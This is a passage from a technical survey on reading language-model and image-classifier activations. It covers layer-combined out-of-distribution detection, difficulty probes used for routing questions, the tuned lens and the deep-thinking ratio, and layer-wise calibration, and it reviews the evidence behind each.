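Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the ten best combinations for a single familiar dataset had many layers in common. But only four combinations were among the 50 best for both ImageNet and Pascal VOC.

Two random selections of 50 from the 562 candidate combinations would share 4.4 on average (50 × 50/562), so an overlap of four is about what chance would produce. Knowing the best layers for ImageNet therefore doesn't seem to help in choosing them for Pascal VOC. However, the four shared combinations did only slightly worse than layers that the entropy rule chose separately for each dataset, with an average FPR95 of 30.0% compared with 28.8%.

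Choosing the layers at random worked about as well on average as using the rule, but the results varied a lot from one draw to the next. The rule probably helps mainly by avoiding an unlucky choice.

### Text classifiers

Single intermediate layers look better for text than for images. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* reports that the last layer is rarely the best for detecting unfamiliar texts, and that the best layer varies with the task. The difference between text and images may be due to the method as much as the kind of data, because that study computes distances and similar scores at each layer and doesn't pass the activations through the final head.

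The study compares its combined scores with an oracle, which is the layer that did best on the test data. The combined scores came close to the oracle on a benchmark with tasks of up to 77 classes. Nobody could use the oracle in practice, because finding the best layer this way requires knowing which texts are unfamiliar. Coming close to it without that knowledge is stronger evidence for combining layers than only beating the last layer would be.

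The oracle's AUROC is not a fair baseline, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If twelve layers were equally good and their measured AUROCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would appear about 0.03 better than a typical one. The oracle's AUROC is also not an upper limit, because the oracle uses only one layer, while a combination can beat every layer in it. In the earlier example, adding two scores with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.76 gave an AUROC of 0.94.

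More layers don't always help with text either, as the smoothness detector BLOOD more often did better with only the last transition.

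## Can a language model's activations show how hard a question is before it answers?

A language model computes activations for the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer, so a probe on those activations can estimate a question's difficulty with almost no extra computation. These estimates agree closely with how hard people find a question, but less closely with how often the model gets it right.

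### Fitting a difficulty probe

1. Put the question in the model's usual chat format and run it through the model once, without generating any text.
2. Record the activation at one layer and one token. This is usually the last token of the prompt, because each token's activation can draw only on that token and earlier ones.
3. Repeat this for several hundred questions of known difficulty and fit a linear probe.
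4. Try every layer and the last few tokens, and keep the combination that works best on held-out questions.

Most studies fit the probe by ridge regression. With h_i for the activation and y_i for the difficulty of question i, it finds the weights w and constant b that minimize

$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\bigr)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The penalty α matters because an activation may contain thousands of numbers, so a probe trained without a penalty on only a few hundred questions could fit the training labels perfectly by chance. The usual measure of success is the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty on new questions, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order.

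### Hard for people or hard for the model?

Human difficulty ratings often come from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

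A student with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The method takes ability into account, so a hard question doesn't look easy just because only strong students attempted it.

The same formula works with models in place of students. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, fitted it to the results of 32 language models. Their difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.55 with the problem ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 0.42 with the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

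The simplest measure of how hard a question is for a particular model is the model's own success rate. If three of five sampled answers are correct, the estimated rate is 0.6. A model's success rates can follow a different pattern from people's, as well as being higher or lower. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions, while models that didn't know a topic stayed close to random guessing at every level.

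### Probes on sixty models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted difficulty probes to 60 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of three problem sets. The table shows the best result for each set.

| Problems | Source of the difficulty ratings | Rank correlation | Model and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, a school mathematics competition | Students | 0.88 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, layer 38 of 80 |
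| Codeforces | Contestants | 0.81 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, layer 42 of 80 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | Language models | 0.58 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, layer 35 of 80 |

The best probes on Llama models used layers near the middle, but those on the two best Qwen models on AMC used layers 61 and 74 of 80.

Larger models did only slightly better. On AMC, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the gap to a perfect correlation by about 10%. Even models with half a billion parameters reached correlations of 0.82 to 0.84, though models that small are unlikely to solve many of these problems. Recognizing that a problem is hard for students therefore doesn't seem to require being able to solve it.

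Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent how hard a problem is for humans better than how hard it is for language models. Their comparison is weak evidence, because the problem sets differ as well as the labels. GSM8K contains only school word problems, which probably vary less in difficulty, and a narrow range lowers correlations. Its difficulty ratings also come from other models' results, which may not match what the probed model finds hard.

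### Both labels on the same problems

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made a fairer comparison by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same AMC problems. They trained and tuned the probes on 800 problems and tested them on 2,975 others. They measured each model's success rate by sampling 50 answers per problem from the Qwen models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort.

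They also trained a baseline that uses no language model. It counts how often each word appears in a question and gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF). The table shows rank correlations.

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
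| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is easier to predict than the model's own success rate, even on identical problems. Noise in the labels explains some of this difference. If a model's true success rate on a question is 0.6, an estimate from five answers has a standard error of 0.22. With 50 answers the standard error falls to 0.07, but the gap between the two correlations is still more than 0.2 for the Qwen models.

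The lower correlation doesn't make the success probe less useful. At every reasoning effort, it predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did.

### How much of the signal is just the topic?

How often each word appears in a question is enough to predict human difficulty with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, so much of what the probe detects may be vocabulary. For example, a question that mentions complex roots is probably harder than one about sharing apples. The probe's correlation is higher than that of word counts by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success. Activations therefore help more in predicting the model's success, although the probe's overall correlation is lower there than for human difficulty.

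Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, ran a stricter check on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with difficulty ratings that they describe as human. Their probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with the ratings. After they controlled for three simpler quantities (topic, prompt length, and the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer), the correlation fell to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B.

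This check may be too strict, because some topics really are harder than others. In a second test, Lee, Yin and colleagues applied the same probes to MATH problems without retraining. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.47 with the official difficulty levels overall, and 0.22 to 0.49 on average within single subjects such as algebra. A probe that detected only the subject would have a correlation of about zero within each subject, so these probes must detect something more specific, though it could still be a narrower topic.

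Some evidence also suggests that the probe doesn't detect information about the model's own abilities. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) predicted the success of eight model configurations on MATH problems in several languages. Probes on each model's own activations had an average AUROC of 0.724, while probes on Qwen3-4B's activations averaged 0.734 across all eight.

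If another model's activations work just as well, the probe probably relies mainly on features of the question. It learns from a given model's past results which features make questions hard for that model. The comparison is imperfect because some of the eight models are smaller than Qwen3-4B and may represent questions less well. The approach comes from *LLM Router* (2026), which uses an open model's activations to predict the success of closed models.

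General-purpose text embeddings, vectors that summarize what a text is about, don't seem to be enough to show how hard a question is. Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, compared a 4-billion-parameter language model with an embedding model of the same size. The embedding model was worse at predicting success on every dataset in the comparison.

### Longer reasoning and less predictable success

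GPT-OSS-20B solves more of the problems people find hard when it reasons for longer. The correlation between its predicted difficulty and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to 0.45 at high effort. The model still wrote longer answers to problems people find hard, including many it could solve reliably.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the model's success became harder to predict. They had the model answer each problem five times and took the most common answer. The average AUROC for predicting whether this answer was right fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The table shows the three parts of this average separately, along with AMC, which the average doesn't include.

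| Test problems | Number | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025, a harder competition | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At high effort the model got 28 of the 30 AIME problems right, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on where the probe ranked two wrong answers. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. AMC is better evidence of a real decline because it has far more problems. The AUROC did not decline on MATH and hardly changed on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (0.71 at low effort and 0.69 at high).

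The fall in rank correlation with the success rate, from 0.58 to 0.40, is also hard to interpret, because much of it could come from the model's higher accuracy alone. If the model solves 80% of the problems every time, those problems all tie for easiest, and a probe that gives every problem a different score can't exceed a correlation of 0.70, even if it orders the rest perfectly. If the model solves only half of the problems every time, the limit is 0.94.

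There are still good reasons to expect some decline. The probe uses an activation from before the reasoning starts, so it can't detect a mistake made thousands of tokens later. Extra reasoning may also fix the most predictable failures and leave those that depend more on chance. Probes applied during the answer might detect such mistakes, but their accuracy needs to be compared with that of predictions from the question alone. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, used the question's difficulty level, topic and surface features, along with the model's identity, to predict whether two small models would eventually succeed, with an AUROC of 0.83.

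Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information about success is still present at high effort but is no longer linear. Their evidence is that a small neural network probe averaged 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. This gain also depends on the two wrong AIME answers. The neural network scored 0.858 on AIME but did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

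### What happens when researchers change the signal

Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. They steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by adding a multiple of the difficulty probe's weights to its activations while it answered MATH problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, shortened the answers and made the model write more Python code. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems.

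This result is weak evidence about difficulty in general. In the published example, the unsteered model repeated one meaningless word until it reached the length limit, while the steered model wrote code and found the answer. Any change that breaks such loops would raise accuracy, whether or not it affects a representation of difficulty. A comparison with random directions of the same size would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include one. Larger models get stuck less often, so they may benefit less from the same steering.

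Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked how well the probes worked while they trained this model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Probes for the human AMC ratings stayed accurate or improved, but those for the GSM8K ratings lost up to half of their correlation in some layers. The GSM8K ratings came from other models' results, so it isn't surprising that they fitted this model less well as it improved.

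Lee, Yin and colleagues included controls when they changed attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They picked the heads in the last layer that responded most differently to easy and hard problems, then strengthened some and weakened others. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a change meant to make problems seem easier lowered a separately trained probe's difficulty estimate by 0.65, compared with 0.07 when random heads were changed. But in Qwen2.5-7B, changing the chosen heads lowered the estimate by 0.14, and changing random heads lowered it by 0.37. In the DeepSeek model, a change meant to make problems seem harder raised the estimate by 0.38 with the chosen heads and by 0.83 with other heads that had similarly large activations. Only some of the tests therefore support a special role for the chosen heads.

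### Transfer to other subjects

A probe would be more useful if it worked on subjects absent from its training data. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained on general trivia and tested on other kinds of question. Instead of fitting a regression, they took the average activation before correct answers, μ₁, and before wrong answers, μ₀, and scored a new question by its position along the line between them:

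$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top (\mu_1 - \mu_0)}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_0 + \mu_1)$$

A baseline used text embeddings from OpenAI. The table gives the range of AUROCs over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
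| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The embeddings usually did better than the activations on trivia, but the activations nearly always did better on other factual questions, which suggests that the embedding baseline had learned patterns specific to the trivia set. The models' stated confidence was a poor predictor on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64. Performance levelled off around the middle layers of each network.

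The same direction worked well for sums such as 5 plus 2, so multi-step problems, rather than mathematics in general, seem to be the obstacle. Activations do contain some information about whether a model will succeed on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K itself and got AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77 on different models. For most of those models, probes trained on MATH did nearly as well on GSM8K. A direction learned from factual recall may be the wrong one for word problems.

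Transfer also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transferred correctness probes between three datasets and measured how much more accurate they were than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes on a Llama model kept 81% of this advantage, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse on average than the constant guess.

*DiffAdapt* (2025) used a difficulty probe trained on mathematics to choose how a model should reason on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects. It reports accuracy 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with a fixed strategy at the same token budget. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how well the probe ranked the MMLU-Pro questions by difficulty.

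### Transfer to other languages

Middle layers have a clearer advantage when a probe is tested on a language it wasn't trained on. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) translated the AMC problems into 20 languages and trained a probe for each language and layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes tested on their training language did best at layer 30 on average, with a correlation of 0.82, while probes tested on another language did best around layer 16, with a correlation of 0.78.

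Using the late layer for other languages lowered the correlation by 0.18, while using the middle layer for the same language lowered it by only 0.01. Someone who doesn't know which languages to expect would therefore do better with the middle layer. The 0.01 drop also means the "best" layer in a single-language study may be only slightly better than many others.

A probe trained in one language can rank questions well in another but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Paganelli and colleagues applied English-trained probes on Qwen3-4B to nine other languages. The average AUROC was 0.729, close to the 0.758 for probes trained on each language, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.125 instead of 0.031. Qwen3-4B's success rate was 72% in English and 15% in Swahili, so the same probe score can't correspond to the same chance of success in both. Training on the same total number of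 prompts, spread over all ten languages, lowered the ECE to 0.043.

### Sending each question to the right model

The main use of these probes is routing, which means choosing a model for each question before any model answers. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) describes another use, in which a probe estimates difficulty for a method that samples several answers and takes a vote. A router typically picks the model i with the highest value of

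$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda c_i$$

where p̂ is the predicted chance of success, c is the cost and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has a predicted chance of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and a strong one has 0.95 and 1. With λ = 0.1 the values are 0.79 and 0.85, so the question goes to the strong model. With λ = 0.2 they are 0.78 and 0.75, so it goes to the cheap one.

Lugoloobi and colleagues routed MATH problems among five options and matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, at about 70% lower cost. This comparison overstates the router's benefit because high effort was already poor value.

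| Choice | Accuracy | Cost of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Always high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, matched to high effort | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, cheaper setting | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Perfect knowledge of which models succeed | 95.7% | $6.37 |

Using medium effort for every problem would have cut the cost by 71% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The router's cheaper setting was slightly more accurate than medium effort and cost 12% less. This comparison is a better estimate of what the probes contributed. On AIME 2025 the router cut the cost by 37%, but that test has only 30 problems.

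Routing also needs probabilities that are comparable across models. In the multilingual test, a router with English-trained probes got at most 80.8% of answers right at the setting chosen on validation data. Recalibrating the probes raised this to 85.0%, and training them on all ten languages raised it to 86.6%. The multilingual router cost 13% less than always using the strongest model, which got 85.9% right.

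Simple rules can capture part of the benefit of routing questions to different models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that an ideal router would answer 31 more of 294 questions correctly than the best of 14 models. Choosing the best model for each type of task recovered 19 of those 31, but this estimate is optimistic because the study chose those models on the same questions.

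Milios and Pal tested whether probes add anything beyond such categories. Their router uses a small model's activations to predict whether each candidate model will succeed and how long its answer will be. Length matters because providers charge by the token, and on one coding benchmark a single model's answers were at least 11 times longer for some problems than for others. Harder problems had longer answers in most of the mathematics and coding sets, but not in knowledge tests. On a mixture of nine benchmarks, the router cost 22% less at the same accuracy than a router that was given each question's benchmark and assumed that benchmark's typical answer length.

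Compared with assuming one typical length per model, predicting length saved 9% to 33% on eight of the nine benchmarks and almost nothing on the ninth. Without any training labels from the new benchmark, the router kept most of its saving on four of seven benchmarks. The router also couldn't replace a strong model where accuracy mattered most, because even its most accurate setting was 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points below the best single model on seven benchmarks.

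## Does a late-settling prediction mean doubt or useful work?

A difficulty probe reads the prompt before the model has written anything. Once the model starts writing, another possible measure of difficulty is the layer at which its prediction for each token stops changing. In image classifiers, answers that settle in a late layer are wrong more often, which suggests that late settling is a sign of doubt. In reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, however, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* that answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often right.

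### The tuned lens

Following a prediction through the layers requires turning each layer's activation into next-token probabilities. The logit lens does this with the model's own output head, but the results can be badly distorted. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the average probability the logit lens gives each token in the vocabulary with the final layer's average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.007 bits.

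One cause is that later layers add corrections whose average isn't zero, and the logit lens leaves them out. Layers also represent the same features differently, while the output head fits only the last layer. The tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer k:

$$\text{TunedLens}_k(h_k) = \text{LogitLens}(A_k h_k + b_k)$$

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only A and b, so that the resulting probabilities match the final layer's as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the correct next token, the lens is unlikely to learn information that the model lacks.

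Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to apply prediction depth to language models. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the layer and the training step after which Pythia 12B's answer no longer changed. The rank correlation between the two was positive on all 11 tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66 and averaging 0.49. With the logit lens, the average was 0.32 and two tasks had negative correlations. Questions that a language model learns later in training therefore tend to settle in later layers, as images do in a classifier.

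That result concerns learning order, not correctness. On one task with two possible answers, Pythia was right only 53% of the time, so a "learned" answer there was often stable but wrong. Late changes also lowered accuracy in three models when the prompt contained wrongly answered examples. Their accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to every token in a long answer.

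1. Use the logit lens to get a next-token distribution at each layer.
2. Measure how far each layer's distribution p is from the final layer's distribution q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where H is the entropy:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

3. Find the settling depth, the first layer where this divergence is 0.5 or less. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.
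4. Count the token as late-settling (a "deep-thinking token") if its settling depth is at least 85% of the number of layers, rounded up.
5. Divide the number of late-settling tokens by the length of the answer. The result is the deep-thinking ratio.

In a model with ten layers, the cut-off is layer 9. The table gives invented divergences for three tokens.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settling depth |
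|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| "so" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 |
| "13" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 9 |

Only "13" settles late, so the ratio is 1/3. The prediction for "so" moves away again after layer 4 and doesn't return until layer 9, but the rule uses only the first layer where the divergence falls to 0.5. Chen and colleagues call their definition strict because it uses the lowest divergence reached so far. Using the lowest value doesn't change the result, since it reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence itself. If a prediction had to stay close, as it does for prediction depth, "so" would settle at layer 9 and the ratio would be 2/3.

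The threshold for settling is also loose. If the final layer puts all its probability on one token, an earlier layer counts as settled once it gives that token a probability of about 0.3, even if it gives 0.7 to a different one. Because the method uses the logit lens without the tuned lens's corrections, some late settling may occur only because the output head decodes the earlier layers inaccurately.

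### How strong is the reversal?

Chen and colleagues tested two GPT-OSS models at three levels of reasoning effort each, along with DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times. The researchers sorted the answers into five equal bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins. The table gives averages over the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark.

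| Measure of an answer | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.69 |
| Self-certainty (distance of the output distribution from a uniform one) | 0.61 |
| Shortness | 0.59 |
| Low entropy | 0.57 |
| Average log-probability | 0.53 |

A correlation over five bins can be high even when the measure barely predicts whether a single answer is right. If accuracy in the bins were 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, the correlation would be perfect, but the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones would be about 0.52. With only five points, two unrelated quantities would also give a correlation of 0.69 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in five. Chance probably doesn't explain a positive average over 32 combinations, but the individual correlations are unreliable.

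The correlations also vary a lot between benchmarks, even for the same model. Qwen3-30B had a correlation of −0.66 on AIME 2024 and 0.91 on HMMT. GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort had a correlation of −0.19 on AIME 2024 and only 0.16 on AIME 2025.

The deep-thinking ratio's lead over self-certainty is fragile too. The ratio had the higher correlation in 20 of the 32 combinations, but nearly all of its average lead comes from two of them, where self-certainty's correlation was strongly negative. Without those two, the averages are 0.681 for the ratio and 0.680 for self-certainty. Avoiding such failures is an advantage, but the results don't show that the ratio is generally the better measure.

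The sign of the correlation can even depend on how one measures closeness. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 with the KL divergence. On HMMT, it was 0.90 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.41 with the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the numerical instability of the KL divergence, but the threshold, which they kept at 0.5, may matter as well. With the KL divergence, this threshold means that when the final layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer must give that token a probability of at least 0.6 to count as settled. Lowering the Jensen–Shannon threshold to 0.25 makes the requirement similarly strict, and in a test on GPQA it also weakened the trend. The positive correlation may therefore depend on a loose definition of "settled".

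### Choosing among answers to one question

The bins mix answers to different questions, so the correlation could appear even if late settling were no use on any single question. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time, with ratios around 0.18, and a hard one right 30% of the time, with ratios around 0.14. Accuracy would rise with the ratio across the bins even if the ratio didn't differ between right and wrong attempts at either question.

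Chen and colleagues' selection method, Think@n, comes closer to testing the ratio within questions. It starts 48 answers to the same question, computes the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, stops the half with the lower ratios, and takes a majority vote among the rest. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Vote of all 48 | Half with the highest ratio | Half with the highest self-certainty |
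|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 84.8% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.8% | 79.9% | 77.1% |

On AIME 2025, Think@n reduced the tokens GPT-OSS-120B used per question from 308,000 to 155,000. But stopping any half of the answers after 50 tokens would save about as much, and a vote among 24 random answers would probably be almost as accurate as a vote among 48. The paper doesn't test that baseline, so the saving is not evidence for the ratio. The gain in accuracy is evidence, but it is small. Qwen3-4B's gain of 3.3 points on AIME 2025 is one question out of 30. The paper also gives two accuracies for GPT-OSS-120B's full vote on AIME 2025, 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another, compared with 94.7% for Think@n.

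Surprisingly, the first 50 tokens of an answer are enough. Using whole answers gave 94.0%, and prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens gave 92.0% to 92.7%. In the two answers the paper prints, the first 50 tokens only begin to set out the problem, and most of the reasoning comes later. A ratio of 0.16 estimated from 50 independent tokens would also have a standard error of about 0.05. If the selection works, it probably detects something about how an answer starts rather than work the model has yet to do.

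### Hard tokens and long answers

Late settling could be a sign of a hard token and still be more common in good answers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to track predictions of individual tokens across the layers of four older models. In two models with 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a three-token name, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Tokens that are easy to predict from the preceding words settle early, which fits the pattern in image classifiers.

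The deep-thinking ratio depends on what kinds of token an answer contains. In Chen and colleagues' example, connecting words settle early and the results of calculations settle late. The number 13 also began to emerge in earlier layers after its first appearance, so repetition should lower the ratio. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, of which 190 settle late, then gets stuck and writes another 1,000 rechecking the same steps, of which 90 settle late. The ratio falls from 0.19 to 0.14, although the number of late-settling tokens rises from 190 to 280.

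The two printed answers, both from GPT-OSS-120B to the same AIME question, look much like this. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, which is about 700 late-settling tokens. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, which is about 3,900 late-settling tokens, and it ends with a guess. If each of these tokens marks extra effort, the wrong answer took over five times as much.

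A high ratio may thus indicate a concise answer with little repetition. This would explain why shortness correlates with accuracy nearly as well, at 0.59 on average. It would also fit the finding that GPT-OSS-120B is more accurate at higher effort despite having a lower ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher effort spreads the computation over more tokens, and warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes. They don't test whether the ratio predicts accuracy among equally long answers to the same question, which would be the best way to separate it from conciseness.

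### Effort or uncertainty?

Late settling also isn't the same as doubt about the next token. After "7 × 8 =", 56 may become the likely answer only in the last layers and still end with a probability of 0.99. Conversely, an early layer may give one word all the probability while the final layer splits it evenly between that word and another. The divergence between those layers is 0.31, low enough for the token to count as settled early even though the final prediction is uncertain. The ratio measures how late the distribution changes rather than how uncertain it is at the end, which entropy measures.

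It is harder to establish whether late changes are useful work. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the current prediction but hardly affected the computations for later tokens. These layers seem mainly to refine the choice of the current token, without producing intermediate results that the model reuses. If so, they would influence the rest of an answer mostly through the token chosen, which could still determine the result of a calculation.

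Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use deeper layers for harder problems. Their depth score, which weights each layer by its effect on later tokens, stayed flat across the five difficulty levels of MATH and as questions required more steps. They used only 20 examples per level, and the score leaves out the work on the current token that late settling is supposed to reveal. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a general link between difficulty and depth than against the deep-thinking ratio.

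A different measure gives some support to the "useful work" reading. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) tracks how far activations move from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change the activation most. In reasoning models, these movements were larger for correct answers than for incorrect ones, especially in mathematics. The difference was weaker for knowledge questions and for models without reasoning training. With Qwen3-4B on MATH problems, the measure still predicted correctness among answers of similar length. This shows only that activations can contain a sign of success that length doesn't explain, because large movements are not the same as late settling.

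*When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.03 between correctness and a depth score based on the size of activations. However, over 90% of the scores lay within 0.01 of one another, so there was little variation to correlate with correctness.

As of the end of 2026, no one seems to have independently retested the link between the deep-thinking ratio and accuracy. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, applied the same thresholds to three smaller reasoning models, but counted a prediction as settled only if it stayed close to the final one from then on. They object that the measure selects too many tokens and doesn't distinguish deep computation from relevance to the answer. Their alternative selects tokens whose last-layer activations are unusually closely related to the correct answer,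 and on average 82% of these also settled late. They take this as evidence that the tokens that matter for the answer need deep computation, but a random selection would give the same figure if about 82% of all tokens settled late under their rule.

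## Are a language model's intermediate layers a better guide to correctness than its output?

The deep-thinking ratio measures how late in the network an answer takes shape. Researchers also use intermediate layers to estimate directly whether an answer is right. One method applies the model's own output head to an earlier layer and uses the resulting probability of the answer. Another trains a probe on answers already marked right or wrong. As with image classifiers, those labels give a probe an advantage over an unadjusted output, whichever layer the probe uses.

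### Confidence from an earlier layer

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of models on multiple-choice questions in many languages. On MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 15 languages, LLaMA3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3 (12.1% and 13.7%), whose training text covered 119 languages.

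They then applied the output head W to every layer. The model's final answer ŷ stays fixed, and the confidence at layer k is the probability that this layer gives it:

$$c_k(x) = \text{softmax}(W h_k)_{\hat{y}}$$

Accuracy therefore never changes. In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. This fits earlier work by Joshi and colleagues. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports that they found a late phase of correction on multiple-choice questions. In most other languages, calibration was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and got worse towards the end. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the languages share a representation in these layers, and that English-centred training then distorts the last layer's confidence in other languages.

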